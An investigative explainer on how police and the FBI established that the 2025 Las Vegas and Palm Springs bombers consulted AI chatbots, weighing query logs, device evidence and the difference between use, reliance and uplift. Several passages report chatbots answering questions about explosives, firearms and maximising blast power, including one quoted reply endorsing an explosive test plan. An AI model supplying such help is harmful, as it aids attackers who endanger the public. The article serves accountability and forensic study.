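# How Investigators Established AI Use in the Las Vegas and Palm Springs Bombings of 2025

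## The two attacks and what "AI assistance" can mean

In 2025 two men in the western United States set off vehicle bombs, one outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day and the other outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May. Both bombers died. The authorities later announced that each man had asked an AI chatbot about explosives while preparing. They based both announcements on records of what the men had typed, and no official claimed to have recognised AI use from the wording of a letter or the way a bomb was made.

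News reports mostly shortened the finding to "used AI to plan the attack". That phrase can mean anything from "he asked a few questions" to "he could not have done it otherwise", and those two claims require different kinds of evidence.

### Las Vegas, 1 January 2025

At about 8:40 in the morning a rented Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup, exploded at the entrance of the Trump International Hotel. The driver was Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, on leave from his base in Germany. He shot himself seconds before the blast, and nobody else died. The Associated Press, in *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025), reported minor injuries to seven people and virtually no damage to the hotel. (One summary of the later police review, The Black Vault's *Las Vegas police release full report on Cybertruck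 explosion*, has six injured. Police said seven from the start, and seven is the usual figure.)

The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department investigated with the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). Army criminal investigators looked into Livelsberger's career and searched his home in Germany. On 9 January the Department of Defense classified a manifesto that police had found on his phone. According to The Black Vault, this ended the local investigation and gave control to federal authorities.

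Two days before the order, Sheriff Kevin McMahill and Assistant Sheriff Dori Koren had told a press conference that Livelsberger planned the attack with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Koren showed reporters a series of the soldier's questions about explosives, firearms, where to buy supplies, and how to buy things anonymously, the local television station KTNV reported in *Investigators* (2025). The department stood by this finding in a 78-page review in November 2025. It concluded that Livelsberger acted alone and used generative AI to help plan the attack, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025).

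### Palm Springs, 17 May 2025

Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, of Twentynine Palms, California, detonated a car bomb at an American Reproductive Centers clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and threw debris across 250 yards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb*. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) reported in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs fertility clinic* that the blast gutted the clinic but damaged no embryos. Bartkus was an antinatalist who believed that nobody should be born without consenting to it. Officials called the attack terrorism, and an FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Force ran the investigation with help from Palm Springs police and the county sheriff.

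On 3 June federal agents arrested a second suspect in this case, Daniel Park, 32, of Kent, Washington, at a New York airport after Poland had deported him. Prosecutors charged him with providing material support to terrorists, alleging that he had shipped and paid for a chemical that can be used to make explosives. He had also stayed with Bartkus from 25 January to 8 February, and according to an FBI affidavit they spent part of that time "running experiments" in a garage.

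The chatbot appears in a single sentence of the Department of Justice's press release on Park's arrest, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors wrote that records from "an AI chat application", which they did not name, show Bartkus researching explosives three days before Park arrived, on about 22 January, nearly four months before the bombing.

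Park died in federal custody on 24 June, before any trial, so the complaint against him remains an allegation. Because both bombers are also dead, no criminal trial has tested the chat records from either attack.

### Three kinds of evidence

An investigator who suspects that an attacker consulted a chatbot can look for evidence at the company that runs the chatbot, on the attacker's devices, and in whatever the attacker wrote or built.

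The company, or provider, holds an account record for each user, which includes identity details, login times, network addresses and, usually, stored conversations. The most important part here is the query log, the time-stamped list of what the user typed, with or without the chatbot's answers. Because the log is stored on the provider's servers, it can survive the destruction of the user's phone. OpenAI gave Las Vegas police logs of this kind, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence, is there a duty to warn?* (2026). To get a log, investigators have to know which provider to ask and which account to ask about. They also need further evidence to show who typed the queries, because the log only ties them to an account.

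Device artefacts are the traces that chatbot use leaves on a phone or computer, such as a saved conversation or an entry in the browser history. They connect the activity to an object that the suspect carried, which helps establish who used the chatbot. But investigators can recover them only if the device survives and they can get into it. Nearly a week after the Las Vegas explosion, they were still trying to open a second phone and a laptop. The police laboratory did extract internet searches and what The Black Vault calls "chat history" from one of two recovered iPhones, though that phrase could cover ordinary messages as well as ChatGPT conversations.

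The remaining kind of evidence is indirect. A textual fingerprint is a feature of wording or style from which an analyst might infer that an AI model produced a text. A procedural fingerprint is a feature of a set of instructions, such as a distinctive step, an odd ordering or an error, that might be traced to a particular source. Investigators have long made procedural comparisons that have nothing to do with AI. In the Palm Springs case, the Los Angeles Times reported that Park allegedly had an explosives recipe similar to the one used in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Such a similarity suggests where a method may have come from but not how it reached the person, since the same instructions can pass through a book, a forum, a friend or a chatbot.

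This is also why fingerprints are much weaker evidence than records here. At best, a textual fingerprint could show that some model probably wrote a passage, but not who asked for it, when, or what the question was. It also requires text that the model wrote. A man who reads an answer on his screen and then acts on it leaves no such text behind, though he may leave a complete log of the conversation.

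### Four claims that news reports merge

A statement that an attacker "used AI" may include up to four claims: that he had access to a chatbot, that he asked it about the attack (use), that he acted on its answers (reliance), and that those answers made the attack easier or more damaging than it would have been with other available sources. Researchers call the size of this last effect uplift. Each claim presupposes the ones before it and is harder to prove.

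An account in the person's name, an installed app or a login is enough to show **access**. OpenAI says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to eWeek's *Florida AG's OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims*. That is roughly one person in nine worldwide, so investigators learn about as little from an account on a bomber's phone as from a search engine on it.

Proving **use** requires the content of the questions. An investigator has to show that the suspect typed them before the attack and that they concerned it. A query log is nearly ideal evidence for this claim, which authorities in both cases supported in public. In Las Vegas the timing is fairly precise. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) places the questions about explosives on the day before Livelsberger rented the truck, and The Star places them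 five days before the explosion. Both descriptions point to 27 December. The public evidence for the Palm Springs claim is weaker, since prosecutors summarised the research in one sentence and the release reproduces none of the questions.

Reports can differ even on who used AI. According to a CNBC story listed in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, both Palm Springs suspects used a chat program to help plan the attack. The Department of Justice release attributes the research to Bartkus alone and dates it before Park arrived at Bartkus's house. The release contains no evidence that Park also used the program, though other evidence may exist.

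To prove **reliance**, an investigator needs the chatbot's replies as well as the user's questions. A log of questions alone doesn't show whether the chatbot answered, refused, or answered wrongly. In the case of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, published records tied to the accused gunman include his questions, but the available reporting lacks ChatGPT's full replies. eWeek notes that without them, it is hard to tell operational help from attempted refusal. Officials in the Las Vegas case also did not disclose the specific results ChatGPT gave about explosives or firearms, according to TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast*.

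Besides the answers, an investigator would need corroboration, meaning independent evidence that agrees with what the record suggests, and preferably evidence that the attacker did something the answer recommended that he had not already decided to do. Livelsberger recorded in his journal that he bought explosive material on 28 December, the day after he asked the questions, and KTNV reported that financial records confirm the purchase. This is good evidence that he asked the questions in earnest, but weaker evidence that he relied on the answers, because someone who had already decided what to buy might well ask about it the day before.

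**Uplift** is a claim about what would have happened without the chatbot, which logs cannot show. Assessing it requires comparing the chatbot's answers with what the attacker already knew, what he could have found through an ordinary web search, and what other people were supplying. This comparison can make the chatbot seem much less important. Law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that Bartkus was skilled in assembling explosive devices and had built rockets for years. He also allegedly had a partner who sent him materials and worked beside him. Livelsberger was a career Special Forces soldier.

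The best-known disagreement about the Las Vegas case looks less like a contradiction once the claims are separated. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* quotes Sheriff McMahill calling it the first incident he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT helped someone "build a particular device". OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. McMahill was claiming reliance, though the publicly available evidence established only use, while OpenAI was mostly disputing uplift. Both could be right, since Livelsberger may have followed answers that he could have quickly found elsewhere.

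OpenAI's reply doesn't rule out uplift either, because the definition includes making an attack easier, and collecting scattered public facts into one answer saves work. Whether it saved these two men enough work to matter depends on the details of each case.

### What the records did not do

The chat records were decisive only for the public finding that the bombers had used AI. As far as officials have disclosed, no other evidence, such as the chemical residue, the bank records or the writings the two men left, pointed to a chatbot. If the conversations had been deleted everywhere before anyone looked, the public accounts of both attacks would probably not mention AI.

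The chat records did not identify the bombers. Livelsberger had no criminal history, and McMahill said that he had not come to the attention of the police or the FBI. Officers served 62 search warrants and retraced his route through phone data, bank records, data from the truck and video from charging stations. An investigator at OpenAI checked for his account only after police had identified him, The Star reported, and SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026) likewise reports that the company looked at the logs only after the attack. In Palm Springs, the FBI had named Bartkus by 18 May, the day after the bombing, and the Justice Department first described his chat records in its announcement of 4 June. In both cases the public learned the bomber's name before it learned of the chatbot use, and an investigation that started without a name would be much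 harder.

Textual and procedural fingerprints played no visible part in either finding, but this does not show that they failed. Neither the Las Vegas police nor the federal prosecutors have described analyzing text for signs of AI use. They may have had no reason to, since the logs showed AI use directly and no official has suggested that a chatbot wrote any of the documents. The FBI did confirm that Livelsberger had written a letter sent to a podcast, but the question there was whether he was the author, not whether he had used AI, and KTNV's report of the confirmation gives no method. Outsiders cannot easily analyze the manifesto from his phone themselves because it is classified.

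## Las Vegas: how police found the ChatGPT queries

Sheriff McMahill named the driver on 2 January 2025, the day after the explosion. On 7 January his department showed reporters the driver's questions to ChatGPT. There are two public accounts of how investigators obtained the questions. In one, OpenAI gave police the logs, and in the other, a police laboratory extracted chat history from a phone.

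### Putting a name to the driver

The fire burned the driver beyond recognition, but some of his belongings survived. The FBI, the ATF and Las Vegas police worked on the truck through the night, McMahill said in a briefing that CNN (2025) broadcast on 2 January. They found a passport, a military ID, credit cards, an iPhone and a smartwatch, according to the Nevada television station 2 News.

Investigators needed more than the papers in the vehicle, which could have belonged to someone else. CNN reported the same day, citing unnamed sources, that the man linked to the truck's rental was serving in the Army. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that police also used an infrared imaging system to make out tattoos on the body.

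The Star's account that police identified Livelsberger "days later" is slightly imprecise. McMahill was already discussing him by name on 2 January, according to MPR News' *Soldier shot self in head before Cybertruck exploded* (2025). Copp, Richer and colleagues published a police photograph of his ID the same day in *Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound* (2025). The date matters because OpenAI began looking for his account only after it had a name.

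### OpenAI's check

The Star's article is a syndicated New York Times piece, which Hoodline (2026) dates to 26 February 2026. Its short account of OpenAI's role does not specify when the company's investigator made the check or when police received the logs. It also does not specify whether the investigator was responding to a police request or had seen the name in the news.

OpenAI described ChatGPT's answers in a public statement right after the press conference on 7 January, so somebody at the company had presumably read the conversation by then. The check therefore probably took place between 2 and 7 January. The handover of the logs is harder to date. A spokesperson said that OpenAI was "working with law enforcement", which would have been true whether police already had the logs or were still waiting for them.

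Nobody has publicly explained how the investigator matched Livelsberger's name to a ChatGPT account. The account presumably included his real name or another detail that identified him. Without such a detail, the investigator might not have found the account.

There is no sign that OpenAI noticed the conversation before the explosion. McMahill didn't think the questions could have raised any flags, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Police* (2025), and OpenAI set up its internal alert channel for worrying conversations only after the attack.

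It is also unclear what legal authority police used. The Star notes that American technology companies generally may disclose a user's conversations only with a judge's permission or in an emergency. One of the 62 search warrants in this case would be an obvious explanation, although the Las Vegas Review-Journal doesn't list OpenAI among investigators' sources. But the newspaper was describing how police retraced Livelsberger's route to Las Vegas, and his chat logs might not have helped with that.

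A later Forbes story does not rule out a warrant in the Las Vegas case. According to Gizmodo, Forbes reported the "first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data" in an unrelated child-abuse investigation. Forbes found that case in unsealed court records, so an earlier federal warrant could have still been under seal. The description also excludes state warrants, such as one Las Vegas police might have obtained from a Nevada judge.

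### The extraction from the phone

The second account comes from the police review of 3 November 2025, an after-action report by the department's office of internal oversight and constitutional policing. Its nine recommendations cover areas such as staffing, communication between agencies and protective equipment. It is a review of the department's performance, not a forensic laboratory's record of what it examined, when and with what tools.

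The Black Vault published the most detailed summary of the digital evidence in the report. It says the department's Digital Forensics Lab extracted data from one of the two iPhones, including the chat history, internet searches, encrypted notes and the manifesto. Fox News, which also saw the report, confirms that forensic analysis of a phone produced the manifesto but doesn't mention chat history. KTNV's *Las Vegas police release action report on Cybertruck explosion response* says more generally that digital forensics recovered information from Livelsberger's "digital footprint". None of these summaries gives a date for the extraction or mentions logs from OpenAI.

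Investigators could read at least part of one phone within about three days of the explosion. Police released new details about the suspect on Friday 3 January, according to CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2025). ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) adds that the department released two letters that week from a phone found in the truck. The letters were in the phone's notes app, so finding them doesn't mean that anyone had found a ChatGPT conversation yet.

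### One copy or two

The two accounts are compatible, since police may have obtained the conversation from both OpenAI and the phone. But if the "chat history" was only text messages, the ChatGPT questions may have come from OpenAI alone.

If police did get the queries from both the phone and OpenAI, it is unknown which came first. They may have seen ChatGPT on the phone and then asked OpenAI for the account's records, or OpenAI may have found the account first and contacted police, who then looked for the same conversation on the phone. Either order fits the known dates, since OpenAI could have begun looking on 2 January and investigators were reading the phone by the end of that week.

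The Star links the check to the public identification and mentions no police request, which slightly favours the idea that OpenAI started on its own. However, Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect poorly on its technology. Neither point is strong enough to establish whether the check or a police request came first.

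Coverage of the press conference doesn't explain how police found the queries either. ABC News quotes McMahill as saying that police had "clear evidence" of ChatGPT use, and KTNV reports that this use had become clear to investigators, but neither outlet says where the evidence came from. Of the later accounts, the newspaper article describes only what OpenAI did, and the police review describes only what the police laboratory did. Neither account shows that the other organisation played no part.

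Even a copy from the phone and a copy from OpenAI might not have been independent. If an examiner opened the ChatGPT app on the phone and it loaded the conversation from OpenAI's servers, the examiner was seeing OpenAI's copy again. A conversation stored on the phone would have been a better check on the company's records. The public descriptions are too brief to tell which the laboratory had.

This uncertainty casts little doubt on the finding that Livelsberger asked the questions. OpenAI accepted in its statement that the exchange had taken place, although the news was bad publicity for the company. The uncertainty matters more to investigators who want to learn from the case, because they can't tell from the public accounts whether Las Vegas police would have found the conversation without OpenAI's help, or how long it would have taken.

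### What police released on 7 January

Police put the questions on slides, and Richard Lawler reproduced four of them in The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025). The published material includes Livelsberger's questions but not ChatGPT's replies, although the headline uses the word "logs."

Some of his questions were about the law, including purchase limits in Colorado and, according to Fortune (2025), whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Others were about where to buy guns, fireworks and explosive materials along his route. He also asked about the properties of explosives, firearms and ammunition, and about phones he could activate without giving personal information.

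Reports differ on that last category. According to KTNV, Koren said that Livelsberger asked how to buy a *firearm* without giving identifying information. CBS News reports that McMahill said something similar about buying a *phone*. Livelsberger may have asked about both, but the phone question is better supported because The Star quotes a question about phones from the logs.

The number of questions is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reports more than 17 prompts within one hour, while the Las Vegas Review-Journal reports 22 queries. The outlets may just have counted differently. Tom's Hardware also reports that police had not released full information on the prompts, so neither figure is necessarily the total. The prompts on the slides were in plain English, with no special phrasing to get around the chatbot's safety restrictions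 ("jailbreaking").

Livelsberger asked ChatGPT the questions on 27 December 2024. He picked up the truck the next day, having moved the booking forward from 30 December, according to The Black Vault. His journal, which investigators found on the phone, records that he bought two guns on the 27th. The news reports give no time of day for either the questions or the purchase, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether he asked about firearms before or after buying them.

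Livelsberger titled his journal "surveillance log", and KTNV reports that police regarded it as a diary of his activities. It is unrelated to ChatGPT's logs. Police used the journal and financial records to compare his questions to ChatGPT with what he did next.

### The unpublished answers

Police have published none of ChatGPT's answers to Livelsberger. The only direct account of them is one sentence from OpenAI, which suggests that the chatbot answered at least some of his questions. It doesn't specify which ones, in how much detail, or where the warnings appeared.

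Tom's Hardware went further, reporting that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger a specific technical figure about firearms and that Koren had confirmed the chatbot was instrumental in making the plan work. Koren's remarks, as quoted by ABC News, don't support this. He called the firearms questions an "important component" of Livelsberger's inquiries and described what Livelsberger was trying to determine, but the quoted remarks don't cover ChatGPT's replies. Koren may have said more at the press conference than ABC quoted, but without a quotation or a published ChatGPT answer, the stronger claim is hard to rely on.

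Journalists asked ChatGPT the same questions. A reporter at the Las Vegas Review-Journal got in-depth answers to 21 of the 22. ChatGPT refused the other, which was about ammunition, and cited its usage policies. This refusal casts some doubt on the Tom's Hardware account, because the question concerned much the same subject as the technical figure that ChatGPT supposedly supplied. Lawler also reported in The Verge that the queries still worked, and that most search methods could find the information.

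These tests indicate how ChatGPT handled such questions in January 2025, but they are a poor substitute for the original answers. A chatbot can respond differently to the same question on two occasions, and its response can depend on what the user asked earlier in the conversation. OpenAI might also have changed the system after the attack. ChatGPT might have answered Livelsberger's ammunition question even if it refused the reporter's, and the 21 answers the reporter received may have differed from the ones Livelsberger saw.

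OpenAI could read ChatGPT's answers when it wrote its statement, so they evidently existed then. It is unclear whether the company included them in the logs it gave to police. The Star refers only to "chat logs", which could mean complete conversations or just the user's side.

### Devices that investigators had not yet read

The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that when police announced the ChatGPT finding, investigators still had a smartwatch to search, in addition to the second phone and the laptop they were trying to open. KTNV doesn't list the watch among the devices they were trying to access, so they may simply not have reached it yet.

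The truck's electronics were little help. Investigators pulled a damaged USB drive from the wreck and recovered partial videos from it. Tesla also helped them recover a chip, but it held only mechanical data. The crash data was no use because the explosion hadn't triggered a crash recording. Tesla told police that the cabin camera recorded only when the truck was in full self-driving mode, and that the system did not save the footage.

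Police had not yet read Livelsberger's laptop or second phone, so they could not tell whether 27 December was the first time he had asked a chatbot about explosives. OpenAI could search its records for the account it had identified, whichever device he had used. But the laptop or second phone might have held traces of another ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's check could miss, or of another company's chatbot, which it would certainly miss. Police had enough evidence to announce that he used ChatGPT, but not yet enough to describe the full extent of his AI use. McMahill told reporters that the investigation was "far from over".

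### The classified manifesto

The Las Vegas police's role in the case ended two days later, when the order classifying the manifesto moved the case to federal control. The Black Vault reports that the police were also told to stop releasing information to the public.

On 7 January, before the order, police were already reviewing the six-page document with the Pentagon, and McMahill released only excerpts because some of the material might be classified. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's account of the after-action report, he had intended to discuss the document more fully at a news conference but learned that the Defense Department had classified it. The Black Vault notes that the after-action report does not explain the decision.

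News coverage sometimes confuses the manifesto with Livelsberger's other writings. Police published two letters he left and excerpts from his journal. He also emailed Sam Shoemate, a retired Army intelligence officer, with allegations about secret aircraft and a government cover-up of war crimes. The podcast The Shawn Ryan Show made that email public. The Black Vault treats the email as a possible version of the manifesto and calls its authenticity unverified. But authorities confirmed on 7 January that Livelsberger had sent it, and KTNV lists the six-page manifesto separately. According to news outlets, the classification order concerned the manifesto from the phone.

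None of the coverage shows that the Defense Department also classified the ChatGPT logs. The logs may have disappeared from view because federal authorities took control of the case, after which local police were no longer free to publish more from the file, even if the chat records contained no military secrets. The slides are public because police showed them two days before the order.

Journalists tried to obtain the manifesto but failed. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *What are they hiding?* (2025), the police first told the newspaper that they were not the document's custodian and that evidence was not a public record. When the newspaper pressed them, they replied that the Defense Department had taken control and that they no longer had "legal possession". The newspaper's lawyer, Ben Lipman, argued that the police were a custodian if they still had a copy, and that under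 Nevada case law another government's wishes did not justify withholding a record. The police did not answer when the newspaper asked whether they still had a copy.

Requests to the federal government had been no more successful by the end of February 2025. The Defense Department had closed the newspaper's request and referred it to the FBI, which had acknowledged the request but not said when it would decide.

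The newspaper was seeking the manifesto, so even a successful request might not have produced any chat records. To check the ChatGPT finding, outsiders would need the full logs with answers and times, the account details linking them to Livelsberger, and the laboratory's report on the phone, which should show when examiners extracted the data and whether "chat history" included ChatGPT. They would also need to know what, if anything, investigators recovered from the remaining devices. The news summaries of the after-action report, published ten months after the explosion, mention nothing from the laptop, the smartwatch or the second phone.

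## Palm Springs: how chat records entered the federal case

The Palm Springs chat records concern the bomber, Guy Bartkus, but they surfaced in a court filing against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of supplying him. In the Las Vegas case, police showed reporters the chatbot questions at a press conference about the man who had typed them. The Palm Springs filing includes an affidavit (a sworn statement of facts) that FBI special agent Andrew Bland wrote to support the criminal complaint against Park. Reporters usually call the two documents together "the complaint".

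### From the clinic to the garage

OPB's *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* (2025) reports that Akil Davis, who ran the FBI's Los Angeles office, said Bartkus had not come to the bureau's attention before. KESQ's *WA man arrested for allegedly aiding Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber* (2025) reports that local police had not flagged either Bartkus or Park. So investigators seem to have learned of the chat records only after the attack, as they did in Las Vegas. No official has said that the chatbot's provider noticed the conversation earlier.

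Bartkus had set up a phone to record the bombing, and the phone survived. Bland wrote that agents found on it an image, labeled "Promortalism", of the car outside the clinic, the Los Angeles Times reported. (Promortalists believe that death is preferable to life.) According to KESQ, evidence from the phone also showed Bartkus pacing outside the car for more than half an hour and speaking into the phone moments before the explosion. Investigators could therefore read at least part of this phone's contents.

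OPB reported on 18 May, the day after the bombing, that officers had also executed a search warrant at his home in Twentynine Palms. FBI agents found chemicals, laboratory equipment and packages with Park's home address on them in the family's detached garage, according to The Blaze's *FBI arrests alleged accomplice in Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*. Park had allegedly told people during his stay that his name was "Steve", so the address was a better lead than the name he gave.

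Accounts differ on how agents got from there to Park. Fox News (2025), citing the complaint, reported that they used the phone from the scene to identify him. Davis said that searches of Park's house in Kent, Washington, led them to his role in the bombing. These may be successive steps, since agents needed a name or an address before searching the house, and the phone or the packages could have supplied one. Neither account says that the chatbot records led anyone to Park.

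Detectives were also going through Bartkus's online chats to learn whether anyone had helped him buy parts or refine the bomb, according to CBS News' *Man charged in Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing after being arrested*. They were presumably looking for conversations with people, but they would also have noticed a chatbot conversation about the bomb. The AI records may have come to light this way, though no official has confirmed it.

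### What the affidavit says about the chatbot

The Department of Justice used the same sentence about the chatbot in both press releases on the arrest, from Los Angeles and Washington. The department stated that "records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus researched" how to make powerful explosions. The sentence dates this research to three days before Park arrived, or about 22 January, and names the materials, including the chemical that Park had shipped to Bartkus.

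News reports citing the complaint gave more detail. According to Ding and colleagues, Bartkus asked the application about explosives, their performance and their ingredients, and the discussion centred on how to get the most powerful blast. The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) quoted part of a reply in which the chatbot agreed that a line of testing, evidently proposed by the user, "could theoretically yield meaningful insights" into how an explosive performs.

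In the Palm Springs case, one sentence of a chatbot's answer is public, but none of the user's questions are, at least in the user's own words. In Las Vegas, police released questions and no answers. The Palm Springs sentence indicates that investigators evidently had both sides of at least one exchange, in which the chatbot went along with the user instead of refusing. The newspaper gives no date for the reply, so it may not come from the conversation of 22 January.

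The Los Angeles press release, updated on 7 November 2025, still does not name the product. The AI Incident Database's *AI Chatbot Allegedly Used to Research Explosive Materials in Palm Springs* calls the chatbot "unnamed" and lists the system as "large language models", the type of AI behind most chatbots. The press reports that draw on the complaint don't name it either. The complaint itself probably doesn't, since reporters had little reason to leave out a name like ChatGPT five months after the Las Vegas announcement.

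The phrase "AI chat application" could also describe a small company's app that sends users' questions to a larger company's model. If Bartkus used such an app, both companies might have held records of the conversation. Prosecutors did not name a company, so the coverage includes no company's account of what its chatbot told him. In the Las Vegas case, by contrast, OpenAI confirmed the exchange and defended the answers within hours.

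The published accounts of the affidavit also don't explain how the FBI got the records. Agents may have found the conversation on the phone from the scene or on another device at Bartkus's home, or obtained it from the provider. The word "records" fits all three. The phone is the simplest explanation, because agents had it from the start and could read it, but no report says the chat application was on it. The timing doesn't settle the question, because agents had 18 days between the bombing and the announcement of the charges, long enough to search a phone and probably long enough to get the records from the provider.

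This gap is tolerable for a reader who only wants to know whether Bartkus used a chatbot, since an FBI agent swore that he did and the quoted reply suggests a real conversation. But an investigator who wanted to repeat the work would have almost no information to work from. The Las Vegas accounts at least identify a company and a police laboratory.

### A dead man's questions in the case against Park

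To convict Park of material support, prosecutors would have had to prove that he supplied something and that he knew or intended that it would be used for a terrorist crime. For the complaint, they needed only probable cause, a much lower standard.

Supplying was easier to prove than knowledge, since the complaint describes purchases, shipments and a payment. The chemical has ordinary uses, so a man who ships it to a friend may not know it is for a bomb. To show that Park knew, prosecutors set out a sequence of events. Park sent the first shipments in January. On about January 22, Bartkus researched explosions involving the same chemical. Park arrived on January 25 and stayed two weeks, during which the two men ran their "experiments" in the garage. Days before the bombing in May, Park paid for one more shipment.

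The chat record shows that Bartkus was thinking about the chemical as an explosive three days before Park's visit began, when he asked how to make a powerful explosion. Without the record, a defence lawyer could have suggested that Bartkus formed his plan in the spring, after Park had gone home, and that the experiments in the garage had a more innocent purpose. Bartkus had built rockets for years, so the suggestion would not have been absurd.

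But the chat record is little evidence of Park's own state of mind. By the prosecutors' chronology, he was not yet at the house when the conversation took place, and the Department of Justice does not claim that he saw it or knew of it. Investigators relied on other evidence to show what Park knew, including his online posts, the relatives' accounts and the explosives recipes. CBS News reported that Davis told reporters the FBI believed Park knew how to make this type of bomb, and that Davis cited a recipe in Park's possession, not the chatbot. The complaint would probably have stood without the chat records.

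The chat records are also weak evidence of when the plot began. According to the press release, the first shipments came "shortly before" Park's trip, so the chemical may have reached Bartkus before or after he consulted the chatbot. Park had allegedly been buying it since 2022. The records show that Bartkus was interested in making a bomb by the time he consulted the chatbot, but he may have been interested much earlier.

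### Which of the two men used the chatbot

Published accounts disagree about who used the chatbot. Ding and colleagues, KESQ and The Blaze follow the official version and say Bartkus did. The Los Angeles Times also attributes the research to Bartkus but doesn't mention the chatbot, so its readers could have taken the research for an ordinary web search. CNBC and The New York Times wrote that both Bartkus and Park used the chatbot. Fox News wrote that Park used it "just days before the attack".

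The Fox News version, that Park did the research days before the bombing, is the easiest to reject. It cites the complaint but differs from the Justice Department's account of the same case on both who did the research and when. Most likely, someone condensed the phrase "three days before Park arrived" into that claim. The same article also reports that six packages of explosive materials were found in Park's house, whereas Davis said, according to the Los Angeles Times, that Park had shipped six packages to Bartkus.

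CNBC's attribution to both men seems to come from a loosely worded opening line. The next sentence in the AI Incident Database's excerpt starts with "Records from an AI chat application", the same words as the press release. If CNBC was working from the release, its source named only Bartkus. The database's own summary repeats the attribution to both men, which makes the claim look better supported than it is.

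The New York Times is harder to dismiss because its reporter quoted a chatbot reply that is not in the press release, so he had presumably seen the complaint or something equally detailed. The article says that investigators "determined" that both men had quizzed the chatbot. It also says that, according to prosecutors, the chatbot helped the men devise recipes for explosives, which is a much stronger claim than the Justice Department's "researched".

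There are two reasons to doubt the newspaper on this point. It appears to have mixed up the two men elsewhere in the article, where it reports that investigators found "multiple recipes for explosives" at Bartkus's home. The Blaze quotes the same phrase from the complaint and places the recipes at Park's house, and the account by Ding and colleagues of handwritten notes there fits this better. (Agents may have found recipes in both places, so this isn't conclusive.)

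The other reason is that prosecutors had a strong incentive to mention any chatbot use by Park that they could prove. They were announcing charges against him and needed evidence of what he knew. A log of Park asking how to make explosives would have been among their best evidence. Instead, they attributed the research to the bomber, who was dead and could not be prosecuted, and dated it to before Park arrived.

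The evidence that prosecutors chose to publish supports only the claim about Bartkus, but it doesn't prove that Park never used the chatbot. According to the Department of Justice, the two men spent part of Park's visit in Bartkus's room. They could have typed questions together on one account, and the log might then not show who thought of each question. Park also agreed to an FBI interview at the airport after his arrest and may have told agents something about the chatbot. The affidavit's exact wording is more reliable than any summary of it, and a passage in it about Park's own questions would change this assessment.

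### How the case ended

Park first appeared in court on 4 June in Brooklyn, before Magistrate Judge Cheryl Pollak. He acknowledged that he knew the charges. Pollak found that he posed a serious risk and ordered him detained until his transfer to California. Reports of the hearing don't mention any argument about the chat records.

As far as the coverage shows, Park never had a hearing at which a judge might have examined the evidence. Fox News reported that he waived his probable cause hearing. His lawyer, Jeffrey Dahlberg, said more precisely that Park reserved the right to have one in California, according to Ding and colleagues. At such a hearing, prosecutors usually call an investigator to testify, and the defence can ask where the evidence came from.

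A grand jury may have made the probable cause hearing unnecessary. Baehr (2025), in *Man arrested in connection to fertility center bombing in California dies*, reports that Park was indicted earlier in June, and federal courts normally skip the hearing after an indictment. Grand jurors consider evidence, but they meet in secret, hear the prosecution's side and never hear a defence lawyer question a witness. Even if they saw the chat records, their decision to indict would not show that the records could withstand a challenge.

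Park died on 24 June, three weeks after his arrest. Staff at the Metropolitan Detention Center in Los Angeles found him unresponsive at about 7:30 that morning, Baehr reported. Employees tried to revive him, and an ambulance took him to a local hospital, where staff pronounced him dead, according to the Bureau of Prisons statement in ABC News' *Alleged accomplice in California fertility clinic bombing dies in federal custody* (2025).

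By then, Park's lawyers had not had a chance at any reported hearing to ask Bland which application Bartkus had used, how the FBI had obtained the conversation, or how agents knew who was typing.

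## What chatbot records contain and how investigators obtain them

The FBI could have copied Bartkus's conversation from a phone or computer, or obtained it from the application's provider. A copy on his phone would have helped show who typed the prompts. The provider's copy would more likely have been complete, and would have come with account information that is never sent to the phone.

### Getting into a phone or computer

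Police in the United States generally need a warrant or the owner's consent to search a phone, and they also need to unlock it. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which, according to police, the suspect agreed to a search and provided the passcode. Officers found conversations in which the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

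When the suspect is dead, examiners often depend on tools that guess or bypass the passcode, and these work on only some phone models and software versions. In Las Vegas, investigators could read one of Livelsberger's phones within days, but not the other.

Once a phone is unlocked, the examiner copies its data and works on the copy. An ordinary backup may miss a chatbot conversation, because phones usually keep each app's files in private storage that other programs can't read. A fuller extraction copies those files too.

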